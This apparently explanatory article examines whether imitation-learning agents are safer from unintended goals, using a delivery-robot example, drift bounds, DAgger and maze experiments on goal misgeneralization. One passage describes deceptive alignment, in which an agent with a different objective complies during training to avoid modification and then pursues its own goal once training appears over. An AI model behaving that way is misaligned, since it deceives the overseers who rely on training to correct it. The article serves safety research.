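# Distribution shift and inner misalignment in imitation-learning agents

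## Imitation learning, distribution shift and unintended goals

Imitation learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system, called the imitator, learns how to act from records of a demonstrator's actions. The demonstrator can be a person or another program. Engineers use imitation learning when good behaviour is easier to show than to describe, as with gripping a wet cup.

One argument for the safety of imitation learning is that a system copying a careful person may stay close to situations in which that person has already acted, and so be less likely to pursue a goal its makers did not intend. The argument draws on two bodies of work with different vocabularies, the statistics of imitation error and the study of unintended goals in trained systems.

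### Policies, trajectories and behaviour cloning

An invented example can illustrate most of the definitions. A robot delivers parcels in an office building. For a few weeks, a courier steers it by remote control while it records its camera images and the courier's commands. On every run, the addressee happens to sit behind the red door, so every parcel goes to the red door.

A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each available action in each situation. At a junction, for example, it might give left a probability of 0.9 and right a probability of 0.1. It is usually written π(a | s), the probability of action a in situation (or "state") s. A trajectory is the sequence of situations and actions that one run produces. Goel, Pei and Wang (2026) describe the standard process for generating one in *Learning When to Stop*. The environment draws a first situation, the policy draws an action,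 and the environment draws the next situation from a distribution that depends on the current situation and action. This repeats for a fixed number of steps. Trajectories therefore depend on both the policy and the environment, and a change in either can lead the robot into new situations.

Behaviour cloning turns the records into a prediction problem. The input is a situation, the correct answer is whatever the courier did there, and the loss for each recorded pair is the negative log-probability that the policy gives to the courier's action:

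loss = −log π(a | s), averaged over all recorded pairs.

With natural logarithms, the loss is about 0.11 when the policy gives the courier's actual turn a probability of 0.9. At a probability of 0.5 the loss is 0.69, and at 0.01 it is 4.6. Training adjusts the policy to reduce the average loss.

*Understanding Adversarial Imitation Learning in Small Sample Regime* (2022) gives a short derivation that explains why the loss uses a logarithm. The probability of a whole recorded run is the product of the policy's probabilities for the actions and the environment's probabilities for what happened next. Taking logarithms turns this product into a sum, in which the environment's terms do not depend on the policy. Minimising the loss therefore selects the policy under which the courier's runs are most probable, and the engineer does not need a model of the building to do it.

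The same paper gives the solution for the simplest case, a policy that is a table with a separate row for every situation. In situations the demonstrator visited, the best table matches the frequencies of the demonstrator's actions. In all others, it assigns equal probability to every action, because the demonstrations provide no information about those rows. A neural network in a new corridor extrapolates from the corridors in its data instead of guessing uniformly, and how it extrapolates depends on its architecture and training as well as on what the courier did.

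*Physical AI*, a survey of robot learning by Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026), contrasts behaviour cloning, which fits the actions in the demonstrations, with reinforcement learning, which maximises the expected sum of rewards over a run. Under reinforcement learning, the delivery robot might earn a point whenever a parcel reaches its addressee, and training would make the actions that led to points more probable. The robot would need no demonstrations, and it may find a shorter route than the courier's or a way to score points that nobody wanted. A behaviour cloner isn't trained to earn points, but it can't distinguish the courier's skill from the courier's bad habits. Many systems go through both kinds of training, often starting with imitation.

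### Two sources of distribution shift

Distribution shift is any difference between the situations a system saw in training and those it encounters in use. It has two sources, which can be distinguished by asking whether the demonstrator, if put back in control, would also encounter the new situations.

Distribution shift is policy-induced when the agent causes it through its own errors. Suppose a car that has learned from a careful driver takes a bend slightly wide and ends up with two wheels on the verge. The driver never did this, so the data contain no example of getting back onto the road, and the car's next action is a poorer guess than its last. Gao and colleagues describe a robot hand whose grasp is slightly misaligned, and they conclude that low error on the demonstrations does not guarantee success when the robot runs by itself. Researchers call the build-up of such errors over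 a run compounding error.

Environment shift is a change in the world or the task, so it would occur even if the demonstrator were acting. Goel and colleagues describe a self-driving car that is trained only on dry, sunny roads and then encounters a blizzard. A human driver would face the same blizzard. More demonstrations from the old environment may not help. If the situations the demonstrator encounters in the new environment never occur in the old one, even infinitely many demonstrations from the old one don't determine the right actions.

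The delivery robot can experience both kinds of shift. If it clips a door frame and stops at an angle the courier never allowed, the shift is policy-induced. A parcel for someone who sits behind the blue door is an example of environment shift, since the courier would have had to deal with it too.

Much of the literature uses the term "covariate shift" here, but its meaning varies, so two papers that offer a remedy for it may be solving different problems. In *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025), the term covers the case where learner and demonstrator start from the same place and drift apart. *Mitigating Covariate Shift in Behavioral Cloning via Robust Stationary Distribution Correction* (2026) reserves it for a data set in which every action is the demonstrator's, but the mix of situations differs from what the demonstrator would normally meet. That paper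 explicitly sets aside changes in how the environment behaves.

### How far apart two distributions are

To prove anything about drift, theorists need to quantify the gap between two probability distributions, and they mostly use two measures. Suppose at one junction the courier turns left 90% of the time and right 10%, while the imitator turns left 80% and right 20%.

Total variation distance is the largest difference in probability that the two distributions assign to any one event. If one distribution gives "left" probability 0.9 and "right" 0.1, and the other gives them 0.8 and 0.2, the distance is 0.1. The measure runs from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). It is useful for safety because it covers every event at once. If the courier's and the imitator's distributions over whole runs are within 0.1 of each other, then any outcome of a run, such as a broken vase, can be at most ten percentage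 points more likely under the imitator.

KL divergence measures how badly one distribution predicts samples from another. For each outcome, take the logarithm of the ratio of the two probabilities, then average these with the first distribution's probabilities as weights:

KL(courier ‖ imitator) = 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.8) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.2) ≈ 0.037

KL(imitator ‖ courier) = 0.8 × ln(0.8/0.9) + 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.1) ≈ 0.044

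The order matters, sometimes enormously. If the imitator never turns right, the total variation distance is still 0.1, but KL(courier ‖ imitator) is infinite because the imitator gives probability zero to something the courier does. KL(imitator ‖ courier) is only about 0.11. A small KL divergence guarantees a small total variation distance (the distance is at most the square root of half the divergence), but this case shows that the converse is false.

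The overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes behaviour cloning as finding the policy with the smallest KL divergence from the demonstrator, averaged over the demonstrator's situations. This is the log-probability loss again, minus a constant for the demonstrator's own unpredictability. At the junction, the average loss is 0.362, of which 0.325 would remain for a perfect copy and 0.037 is the divergence. Because the average covers only situations the demonstrator visits, a policy can have a low error there and still have a large one over the situations it reaches itself.

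Total variation distance can also measure both sources of shift on the same scale. The distance between the situations in the training data and those the imitator meets in a new building is at most the environment shift plus the policy-induced shift. The environment shift is the distance between the situations the courier meets in the old building and those the courier meets in the new one. The policy-induced shift is the distance between the situations the courier meets in the new building and those the imitator meets there. Copying the courier more exactly can shrink only the policy-induced shift.

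### Goals nobody intended

After training, the robot might have learned to go to the addressee or to go to the red door. Both goals lead to the same actions in every recorded situation, so they have exactly the same loss, and another thousand runs to the red door would not distinguish them. "Go to the red door" is a proxy goal. It can be distinguished from the intended goal only in a situation where the two lead to different actions, such as when the parcel is for the person behind the blue door.

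*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) formalizes the same idea. Training is ambiguous between the intended goal and a proxy if exactly the same policies are optimal for both in every training environment. The ambiguity is harmful if, in some other environment, every policy optimal for the proxy does very badly on the intended goal. The red door example meets both conditions.

The vocabulary for such failures comes largely from *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* by Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019). Their toy example, which is similar to the delivery robot, is a maze agent that learns to reach doors when all the doors are red. They call a system an optimiser if it searches internally through possible outputs or plans for those that score well on an objective represented inside it. Training is itself such a search, and they are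 concerned that it may produce a model that is also an optimiser, which they call a "mesa-optimiser", or inner optimiser. The definition depends on a system's mechanism, not its behaviour, so a bottle cap is not an optimiser even though it keeps water in very reliably. A delivery robot is an inner optimiser if it compares several routes internally and takes whichever ends nearest a red door, but not if it maps camera images straight to turns.

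In 2019 this was mostly conjecture. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) analysed a network that plays the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban and found something close to what had been conjectured. The network extends candidate paths forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, and prunes those that hit obstacles. Erasing the stored contents of 37 of the channels that hold these plans reduced the solve rate by 41.3%, compared with 10.5% for 37 channels that do not hold them. However, the network learned from rewards, so the result is not evidence about agents trained by imitation.

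Hubinger and colleagues then distinguish outer misalignment, a gap between what the designers want and the objective they train on, from inner misalignment, a gap between that training objective and the objective the inner optimiser pursues. A faithful copy of the courier would be an outer failure if the courier had misread the address list and delivered to the wrong people. If the courier was right every time and training still produced an agent that seeks red doors, the failure is inner. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) applies the term "inner misalignment" more widely, to any gap between the training objective and the objective that best describes what the system does. The wider sense suits imitators better because it does not assume any particular internal mechanism. In this sense, a system is inner misaligned if it pursues a goal other than the one its designers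 meant the training objective to instil.

Deceptive alignment is a special case that requires much more of the agent. An inner optimiser with a different objective works out what training selects for and complies so that training will not change its objective. Hubinger and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that wants to reach corner B of a grid while training selects for corner A. The agent makes five runs, and training can modify it only after the first two. If it goes to B on the first run, training rewrites its objective and it reaches B only once. If it goes to A twice and then to B, it reaches B three times. To behave this way, the agent must have an objective that extends beyond the next update, have some model of what training selects for, and expect the threat of modification to end. The red-door robot does not need to meet any of these conditions, or even to know that it was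 trained. A deceptively aligned agent would watch for distribution shift as a sign that training was over.

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) uses the term "goal misgeneralization" for an agent that still acts capably in a new environment but earns little reward, apparently because it is maximising some other reward. In the paper's best-known case, a game agent ran past a coin once the coin was no longer at the end of the level. The formal definition compares two explanations of the agent's trajectories, one in which they come from something that pursues a reward and one in which they come from a fixed, unoptimised device. Goal misgeneralization requires that reward be low and that the goal-directed explanation fit better.

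That definition rests on rewards, so it does not directly cover an imitator. Shah and colleagues extend it to any learning system. Under their version, a system misgeneralizes its goal if, in the new situation, it still has the capabilities that the intended goal requires but its behaviour fits a different goal. The system need not represent a goal internally, and they note that the failure can occur without any internal search. A robot that has learned only an association between red paint and driving forward can therefore misgeneralize its goal without being an inner optimiser.

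Not every failure in a new situation comes from a wrong goal. If the robot stalls in the lobby because new lighting has washed out its camera image, it has failed through lack of competence. If it steers around the furniture and delivers the blue-door parcel to the red door, it is still competent but is pursuing the wrong goal. Langosco and colleagues consider this second failure potentially more dangerous, because a capable agent can use its abilities to reach arbitrarily bad outcomes, whereas an incompetent one risks only accidents. The two failures also need different remedies. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) points out that a better model of the world should make a planning agent less clumsy, but if the agent has the wrong goal, the same improvement makes it better at pursuing that goal.

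There is some evidence that agents behave consistently enough outside training to be described as having goals. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) studied 108 maze agents, each of which had learned to reach one or two particular objects. They put the agents in mazes with pairs of objects and fitted one score per object for each agent. On pairs held out from the fitting, the scores correctly predicted in 89.73% of cases which object the agent would more often reach first. These agents also learned from rewards, so the result supports talk of goals in general more than it supports any claim about imitators.

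Does an agent that learns by imitating a demonstrator stay close enough to familiar situations to lower the risk that it pursues an unintended goal? If the risk does fall, is that because the agent has learned the right goal, or because it rarely meets situations where its behavior would reveal a wrong one?

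## What the proposed link says and what it needs

Arguments for the safety of imitation reach different conclusions. Cohen and Hutter (2025), in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, argue that advanced imitation learners would probably not cause human extinction, and they rebut six arguments to the contrary. The claim about distribution shift also covers lesser harms and gives a specific reason to expect them to be rare. It has four premises.

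1. In the situations the demonstrator met, the imitator acts as the demonstrator did.
2. Because it acts that way, its own runs stay among situations of the same kind.
3. A proxy goal does harm only in distinguishing situations, where it calls for different actions from the intended goal.
4. Distinguishing situations were either common in the demonstrations, so that training corrected the goal, or rare there, so that they are also rare in use.

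If all four hold, an imitator seldom acts on an unintended goal. It does not follow that the imitator has the intended one.

The premise about harm is nearly true by definition. When the intended goal and another goal call for the same action, any harm from that action would also have occurred if the agent had pursued the intended goal.

The premise about matching is weaker than it looks, for two reasons. First, behaviour cloning minimises average error, so a policy can match the demonstrator very well overall and still be wrong in a situation that makes up a thousandth of the data. Second, situations that differ for the demonstrator can look the same to the imitator. *Causal Imitation Learning Under Measurement Error and Distribution Shift* (2026) models a demonstrator who acts on a visible state and on a second variable that the imitator's policy does not take as input. The relation between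 the two variables can then change while the demonstrator's rule stays fixed. Suppose the delivery robot's courier reads the name on each parcel, but the robot's camera sits too high to see the label. Parcels for the blue door and the red door produce the same images, so the robot can see only familiar images in a situation the courier never met. Any measure of closeness therefore has to cover everything the demonstrator acted on, including the labels.

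The other two premises depend on quantities: how often distinguishing situations occurred, and how far the imitator's runs are from the demonstrator's.

### How often a wrong goal could show

Let D be the event that a run contains at least one distinguishing situation. Let p be the probability of D under the demonstrations, and let δ be the total variation distance between the demonstrator's runs in training and the imitator's runs in use. The probability of D can then differ by at most δ:

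P(D in use) ≤ p + δ

If p is 0.1% and δ is 2%, at most 2.1% of episodes in use contain a distinguishing situation, or 21 in 1,000. The distance δ accounts for 20 of those 21, so an engineer who knows only that such situations almost never came up in the demonstrations still knows very little about how often they come up in use.

The bound is for the worst case, in which all the displaced probability goes to distinguishing situations. If the robot differs from the courier mainly in clipping door frames, the true figure may stay near 1 in 1,000. If the difference comes from people changing desks, most of the displaced probability goes to situations where the two goals conflict.

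It is also easy to underestimate the probability p by counting distinguishing situations in recorded runs. When p is 0.1%, there is about a 61% chance that 500 independent runs contain none. Counting these situations also requires knowing which proxy goal to look for.

The second bound splits δ into the environment shift, δ_env, and the policy-induced shift, δ_pol, both measured over whole runs. By the triangle inequality (a direct distance is never longer than a detour through a third point), δ ≤ δ_env + δ_pol, and

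P(D in use) ≤ p + δ_env + δ_pol

If the 2% is 1.5% from the environment and 0.5% from the policy, a perfect copy removes only the policy's share and lowers the bound from 21 episodes in 1,000 to 16. If reorganising the office raises δ_env to 50%, the bound is still 50.1% even with a perfect copy. If the demonstrator's situations in the two environments do not overlap at all, δ_env is 100% and the bound excludes no outcome. Goel and colleagues accordingly call the classical guarantees for imitation "vacuous" under even modest changes in dynamics.

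The policy-induced part is easier to analyze. *Imitation Learning as f-Divergence Minimization* (2019) uses the triangle inequality to bound the distance between whole runs by the distances between the two policies' actions at each step. Later theorems give the rate at which these per-step distances accumulate.

Neither bound limits how bad the event is. A delivery robot that takes one parcel in fifty to the wrong door is a nuisance if the parcels hold stationery, but the same 2% error rate is serious if one of them holds a patient's medication or a colleague's disciplinary file. If the harm in a run ranges from zero to a maximum H, the expected harm per run under the imitator exceeds the expected harm under the demonstrations by at most δ × H. With δ at 2%, that is 20 pence a run if the worst outcome costs £10, and £2,000 a run if it costs £100,000. If H has no known upper bound, a small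 δ does not bound the expected harm either.

Repetition matters too. At 2.1% per run, 100 independent runs have an 88% chance of including at least one distinguishing situation.

### Forming a goal and expressing it

An agent forms a proxy goal during training. It expresses that goal later, when it meets a distinguishing situation and acts differently than the intended goal requires. Both bounds concern expression, and neither makes the proxy less likely to have formed.

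Suppose the robot copies the courier perfectly and stays in the old building, where every addressee is behind the red door. It can work there for ten years without a misdelivery, whichever goal it has. That record is good evidence that it will deliver the next parcel for the red door correctly, but not evidence of how it will handle its first parcel for the blue door.

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* shows that if training may produce any agent that is fully capable in the training environments, and those environments are ambiguous between the intended goal and a harmful proxy, then training may produce an agent that pursues the proxy in other environments. The result does not depend on learning by trial and error. One of the paper's examples is supervised learning, in which a human engineer labels pieces of code as correct or incorrect. Even if every label is right, the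 trained system may have learned to predict either whether code is correct or what the engineer would say about it. The two policies differ only on code whose faults are too subtle for the engineer to notice.

That result shows only what may happen, since real training procedures do not pick at random among the agents that fit the data. Brown and Young try to predict which goal an agent's training history will favour. They borrow from psychological models of associative learning and propose that an agent's goals reflect a few underlying variables that change predictably during training.

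Some evidence suggests that proxies are more likely to form when an agent keeps to a narrow set of trajectories. In *Bad Habits*, Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek (2023) trained agents in a T-shaped maze with a green goal and a purple goal. A signal at the start showed which goal would earn the reward. An agent that always takes the shortest path soon no longer needs to remember the signal, because being on the green path implies that the signal was green. When the researchers then put ice in the middle of the maze, agents slipped from one path to the other and could no longer choose the correct goal.

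The breadth of the training data made a large difference. Agents trained with PPO, an algorithm that learns only from its current policy's runs, at first improved in the icy maze and then got worse as they settled on one route. DQN, which learns from a store of past experience, kept choosing correctly when the store held 100,000 steps but got worse when it held only the latest 10,000. Replacing 20% of the PPO agents' actions with random ones prevented the decline in this maze, but random actions weren't always enough in another maze, where the agent had to fetch a key.

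These agents were trained with reward in very small worlds, and Suau and colleagues make no claim about how often the effect occurs in realistic ones. The agents also produced their own narrow data. *Breaking Habits* (2025), a follow-up, notes that imitation-learning research on similar false correlations concerns cases where the agent did not help create them. An imitator's narrow data would come from the demonstrator, and a courier who never takes a wrong turn could supply the same misleading correlation as a PPO agent that has settled on one route. If so, very consistent demonstrations may be easier to copy closely, but they leave the imitator with less evidence about what the courier was trying to do.

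### A formal model and three mazes

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) provides the most direct evidence on how common distinguishing situations must be before training corrects the goal. In the paper, a "level" is a complete layout of a game. A level is non-distinguishing if every policy that is optimal for the proxy goal is also optimal for the true goal. It is C-distinguishing if at least one policy that is optimal for the proxy goal falls short of the best possible true return by more than C. In a proxy-distinguishing distribution shift, the fraction of C-distinguishing levels rises from α in training to β in deployment, and all other levels are non-distinguishing. The dangerous case has α near 0 and β near 1.

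The first theorem concerns the usual reinforcement learning objective of maximizing expected return over a fixed mix of levels. Real training stops slightly short of the optimum, so the theorem allows a policy's expected return to be up to a small amount ε below the maximum, with returns scaled between 0 and 1. If α ≤ ε, some policy comes within ε of the maximum in training but pursues the proxy perfectly in deployment, where it loses more than β × C.

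The proxy-seeking policy loses nothing on non-distinguishing levels and at most 1 on each of the others, so its average loss in training is at most α. With α at 0.1%, β at 90% and C at 0.5, it loses at most 0.001 in training and more than 0.45 in deployment. The theorem shows that such a policy is acceptable under the training objective, but leaves open whether training will find it. *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri et al., 2025) proves a similar result, that a small average error in a learned reward does not guarantee good behaviour once a policy optimises that reward and shifts the distribution.

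The second theorem replaces the fixed mix with an adversary. Regret is the gap between the best possible return on a level and the return the policy gets. The adversary picks the levels where the policy's regret is greatest, and the policy is trained to make that greatest regret as small as possible. A policy whose greatest regret is within ε of the minimum is also within ε of the best true return in deployment, whatever α and β are. This is because regret in deployment cannot exceed regret on the adversary's levels, and a policy that sees the whole level could in principle bring its regret to zero everywhere. If the policy sees only part of the level, the guarantee can weaken. The guarantee also requires that the adversary can reach the distinguishing levels, that the agent can train in them, and that the reward there is correct.

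Abdel Sadek and colleagues then trained agents in three kinds of maze, varying α from 0.001% to 10%, with 0% and 100% as baselines. The standard method, domain randomization, draws levels from a fixed mix. It failed until distinguishing levels were fairly common.

| Maze | True goal | Proxy goal | Share of distinguishing levels at which domain randomization generalized correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
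| Cheese in the Corner | Reach the cheese | Reach the top-left corner | About 10% |
| Cheese on a Dish | Reach the cheese | Reach the dish | About 1% |
| Keys and Chests | Open chests | Collect keys as well as opening chests | About 10% |

Below these shares, the agents still performed well on non-distinguishing levels and did well at the proxy on distinguishing ones. Their failures therefore came from pursuing the wrong goal, not from a lack of competence.

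The thresholds depend on how the agent's input is encoded and how long it trains. In the dish maze, the input encoded the dish's position six times and the cheese's once. When the researchers encoded each position once, domain randomization was fairly robust even at small α, and adding copies of the dish's position made it much more prone to failure. Longer training helped a little. At α = 0.1% in the same maze, the agents gradually stopped misgeneralizing after 200 million steps, but at lower α, even 1.5 billion steps of domain randomization did not match what most of the regret-based methods achieved within 200 million.

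Those regret-based methods store levels on which the agent's estimated regret is high and train on them repeatedly. All of them generalized correctly in the corner maze at α = 1%, where domain randomization did not. The strongest, ACCEL, also edits the stored levels. When the researchers gave it the exact best possible return for each level, so that it had to estimate only the agent's own return, it was very robust in all three mazes at every positive α they tried. But when it also had to estimate the best possible return from past runs, it did worse than domain randomization in Keys and Chests. Agents seldom get high returns by chance on levels with few chests, so the estimates of the best possible return were poor. *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (Mead, Lacerda and colleagues, 2025) likewise reports that current regret approximations fail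 to identify challenging levels.

These results cast doubt on the premise that distinguishing situations are either common enough for training to correct the goal or too rare to matter. In two of the three mazes, domain randomization failed to correct the goal when distinguishing levels made up 1% of training. Yet even if the mix of levels never changed, 10 of every 1,000 episodes would still expose the wrong goal. A defender of the link has to show that p lies outside this middle range, which can be wide.

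### From rewards to demonstrations

These agents all learned from rewards, but the classification of levels applies unchanged to imitation, because it depends on the goals and the environment and not on how the agent learned. The averaging argument behind the first theorem also applies, with imitation loss in place of lost return. Suppose an imitator copies the courier everywhere except where the two goals conflict, and at those decisions gives the courier's action a probability of only 0.01. Each such decision has a log-probability loss of 4.6. If 1% of runs involve the blue door, a run has 200 decisions, and only the final turn differs between the doors, then the goals conflict at only one decision in 20,000. The average loss rises by about 0.00023, which an engineer would have trouble noticing.

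In this respect imitation may be at a disadvantage to reward training, where the same wrong turn loses the whole reward for the episode. But the recording shows the imitator the correct turn, whereas a reward learner first has to find it by chance. Log-probability loss also penalises confident mistakes heavily, so a few blue-door runs could have a large effect. It isn't clear which of these differences matters more, and the thresholds of 10% and 1% can't be used as estimates for behaviour cloning.

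The experiments also provide less evidence about staying close than they might appear to. The probability of a distinguishing level rises from α in training to β in deployment, so the total variation distance between the two distributions of levels is at least β − α. The researchers tested on levels that were almost all distinguishing. With α at 1%, the environment shift alone is therefore close to 99%, and more faithful copying could not have reduced it. The mazes test which goal the agent learned in training, under conditions where a wrong goal would almost certainly show.

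The regret-based remedy needs the most adaptation. An adversary could look for situations where the imitator and the demonstrator would act most differently, but somebody would then have to stage those situations, and the demonstrator would have to act correctly in them. A fixed set of recordings doesn't allow that, though engineers can give more weight to any blue-door deliveries it already contains, provided they recognise them.

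Better judgement about the recorded situations does not fill the gap. In *Reinforcement Learning from LLM Feedback to Counteract Goal Misgeneralization*, Nait El Barj and Sautory (2024) asked the language model GPT-4 Turbo to examine the runs of a maze agent whose cheese always lay in or near one corner. In 80% of queries, it recognised that the agent's training could not separate the cheese from the corner. They then collected its preferences between pairs of runs from mazes with the cheese in random places, used these to build a new reward, and continued training in the original mazes. Generalization improved for seven of the ten sizes of region in which the cheese could appear, but not when the region was a single square, so that cheese and corner always coincided. Similarly, more careful judgement would not help the courier while every parcel was addressed to someone behind the red door.

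## How far an imitator drifts from the demonstrations

Assuming that an imitator stays in the states the demonstrator visited means assuming that the policy-induced shift, δ_pol, is small. Most of the theory studies this shift indirectly, through how much worse the imitator performs than the demonstrator over T steps. Depending on the assumptions, this performance gap may not grow with T at all, or it may grow exponentially. All of these results assume a fixed environment, so δ_env is zero.

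### The quadratic bound

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, proved the classic result, a bound that grows with the square of the run's length. Let ε be the probability that the imitator's action differs from the demonstrator's, averaged over the T steps of the demonstrator's runs. Let each step cost between 0 and 1. Then

imitator's expected cost ≤ demonstrator's expected cost + T²ε

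The proof is short if the demonstrator always acts the same way in the same situation. Start the imitator and the demonstrator on the same run, side by side. Until they first disagree, they are in identical situations. The probability that they first disagree at step t is therefore at most ε_t, the imitator's error rate at step t of the demonstrator's runs. After that, the imitator may be somewhere the data never covered, so the proof assumes the worst: the imitator pays 1 at every remaining step and the demonstrator would have paid nothing. Counting step t itself, T − t + 1 steps remain. Adding up over all the steps at which the first disagreement could come gives

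extra cost ≤ Σ ε_t × (T − t + 1) ≤ T × Σ ε_t = T²ε

With an error rate ε of 0.001 and T = 100 steps, the extra cost is at most 10, out of a possible 100. If each mistake affected only the step on which it happened, the extra cost would be about Tε, or 0.1. The extra cost can reach 10 only if all the error falls on the first step, where the imitator would be wrong 10% of the time. If the error is spread evenly, the extra cost is at most 5.05.

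*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) cites a sequence-prediction problem in which quadratic growth can occur. The learner sees the correct previous output during training but its own previous output in use. The paper's formula for the expected number of mistakes gives about 4.7 at the values above, which is the number that results if each slip flips a yes-or-no sequence to the wrong values and only another slip flips it back.

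The side-by-side argument also bounds the drift itself, which matters more for the safety claim than the cost does. The probability that the imitator disagrees with the demonstrator at least once during a run is at most Tε, so the total variation distance between their distributions over whole runs is also at most Tε. An error rate of 0.001 over 100 steps therefore adds at most ten percentage points to the earlier bound on distinguishing situations, P(D in use) ≤ p + δ_env + δ_pol. Over 1,000 steps the limit is 100%, which is uninformative. This argument guarantees a δ_pol below 0.5% over 1,000 steps only if the error rate is below five in a million.

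### Learning to recover

In *An Invitation to Imitation*, Bagnell (2015) describes a linear model that learned to steer a car in a video game by predicting a person's steering angle from the screen. The model's error on held-out data was close to its error on the training data, so it was not overfitting. It still failed three or four times a lap, and it kept failing several times a lap however much training data was added. Its errors compounded because small steering mistakes took the car to the edge of the road, where the person had rarely driven.

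The model needed examples of how to get back. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell's algorithm, DAgger (short for Dataset Aggregation), collects them as follows.

1. Record the demonstrator's runs and train a first imitator on them.
2. Let the current imitator act, and record the situations it reaches.
3. Ask the demonstrator for the right action in each of those situations. The imitator does not carry these actions out; they serve only as training data.
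4. Add the new pairs to all the earlier data, train a new imitator on the whole collection, and go back to step 2.

After the last round, the engineer keeps whichever imitator does best on validation runs. In an optional version, the demonstrator also controls a share of the steps that shrinks each round. This prevents the early, error-prone imitators from filling the data with situations that later ones will never reach. In the driving game, DAgger quickly reduced failures to nearly zero per lap with the same number of examples from the demonstrator.

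DAgger would work in much the same way for the delivery robot. After the robot clips a door frame and stops at an odd angle, the courier looks at the camera image and enters the turn that would free it.

The first of the guarantee's two parts concerns error. Suppose the loss is strongly convex (roughly, bowl-shaped) and each round supplies unlimited runs. Then, after a number of rounds roughly proportional to T, at least one of the imitators has an error rate on its own runs close to the average loss of the best single policy for all the data collected. If no available policy can copy the courier in all the situations the imitators reached, that loss is high and the guarantee is weak.

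The second part turns error into cost, and it needs a recoverability condition. Let u be the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the demonstrator takes over immediately afterwards. Ross and colleagues imagine a series of runs in which the imitator acts for the first t steps and the demonstrator finishes. Moving the handover one step later changes the expected cost only if the two would have acted differently at that step, and then by at most u. Adding up these changes gives

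extra cost ≤ u × T × ε

where ε is now the error rate on the imitator's own runs. With ε at 0.001, T at 100 and u at 1, the limit is 0.1. If a mistake takes five steps' worth of cost to undo, it is 0.5. If mistakes are permanent, u can be as large as T, and the limit is 10 again. Recoverability is a property of the task and the demonstrator, and no training method can supply it. A courier can back a robot away from a door frame in a few moves, but not up a flight of stairs it has fallen down.

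DAgger supports the premise less than its success in driving might suggest. For the same error rate, the side-by-side argument gives the same limit as before, Tε, on the distance between whole runs. DAgger improves what happens after a mistake. A DAgger-trained robot can therefore have a low cost while spending a good deal of time in places where the courier would never have steered it. DAgger requests a correction at every step, not just when the imitator is unsure, but the robot still can't learn anything about the blue door from the courier's corrections if no parcel for that door comes up in training.

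### When the length of the run stops mattering

The quadratic bound takes the error rate as given. Foster, Block and Misra (2024) studied how small the error becomes when the imitator trains on complete runs with log-probability loss. They found that the quadratic dependence on T disappears under realizability, the assumption that the demonstrator's policy is among those the learner considers.

A simple case shows why. Suppose the learner considers N policies, one of which is the demonstrator's, and none of them ever acts at random. A policy that disagrees with a recorded action gives that action probability zero, so its log-probability loss is infinite and training discards it. Let q be the probability that a policy disagrees with the demonstrator somewhere in a run. That policy survives n independent recorded runs with probability (1 − q)^n, which is at most e^(−qn). It follows that, except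 with some small probability η, every surviving policy has

q ≤ ln(N/η) / n

With a million candidate policies, 1,000 recorded runs and η at 1%, q is at most 1.8%. The formula for q does not include T, and q also limits the total variation distance between whole runs, so δ_pol is at most 1.8% whether a run has 100 steps or 10,000. If a failed delivery carries a penalty of 1 and nothing else is penalized, the extra penalty is at most 0.018 per run. If every step can carry a penalty of up to 1, the limit is 0.018 × T, which grows linearly with T rather than quadratically.

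This is consistent with Ross and Bagnell's bound of T²ε, where T is the length of a run and ε is the error per decision. Longer runs give the learner more labelled decisions, so ε can fall as T grows. If ε = q/T, their bound becomes qT, which is the same linear limit.

If the demonstrator sometimes acts at random, the choice of loss matters more, because even a perfect copy will often pick a different action from the recorded one. The KL divergence between the demonstrator's distribution over whole runs and the imitator's is the sum of the divergences between their action distributions at each step, averaged over the situations the demonstrator encounters. The environment's probabilities cancel, as they did in the derivation of the loss. Minimising log-probability loss therefore fits the distribution of whole runs directly, while minimising the number of mismatched actions does not.

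This result depends mainly on two conditions. The first is that the learner uses the same rule at every step. If it could pick a separate rule for each step, ln N would grow in proportion to T and the dependence on length would return. The second is realizability, which Bagnell considers generally far too strict an assumption. The driving game fits that view. A linear function of a simplified screen image is unlikely to match a human driver exactly, and if no candidate has q near zero, the learner cannot find one even with more data.

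### Small errors in continuous control

The elimination argument also relies on treating actions as either matching or not matching. A command to a robot arm is a set of real numbers, and no trained network reproduces them exactly. Two deterministic policies whose commands always differ by a micrometre have a total variation distance of 1, the maximum, although their runs might look the same. Control researchers therefore measure how far apart the two runs are in space.

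How far an imitator drifts depends on whether gaps grow or shrink over time. Suppose the imitator's arm starts 0.01 mm away from where the demonstrator's would be. If the gap grows by 10% at every step, it is about 138 mm after 100 steps. If existing gaps instead shrink by 10% at every step, the arm stays within 0.1 mm of the demonstrator's position even if the imitator adds a new error of 0.01 mm each time.

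*Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (Zhang, Pfrommer et al., 2025) calls a system stable if the effect of a disturbance fades in this way. It restates two discouraging theorems by Simchowitz et al. (2025). In both, the system is stable as long as the demonstrator is in control.

The first theorem covers systems that are also stable when the agent makes no corrections, such as an arm whose low-level controller tracks position commands. Even for these systems, any learning method that produces a smooth policy based only on the current state will, on some task, have an error over the run that exceeds its error on the demonstrations by a factor that grows exponentially with T. The theorem also requires any randomness in the policy to be the same in every state. The second theorem covers systems that need constant correction, like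 a broom balanced on a palm. On some tasks of this kind, every learning method that sees only the demonstrator's own runs has the same problem.

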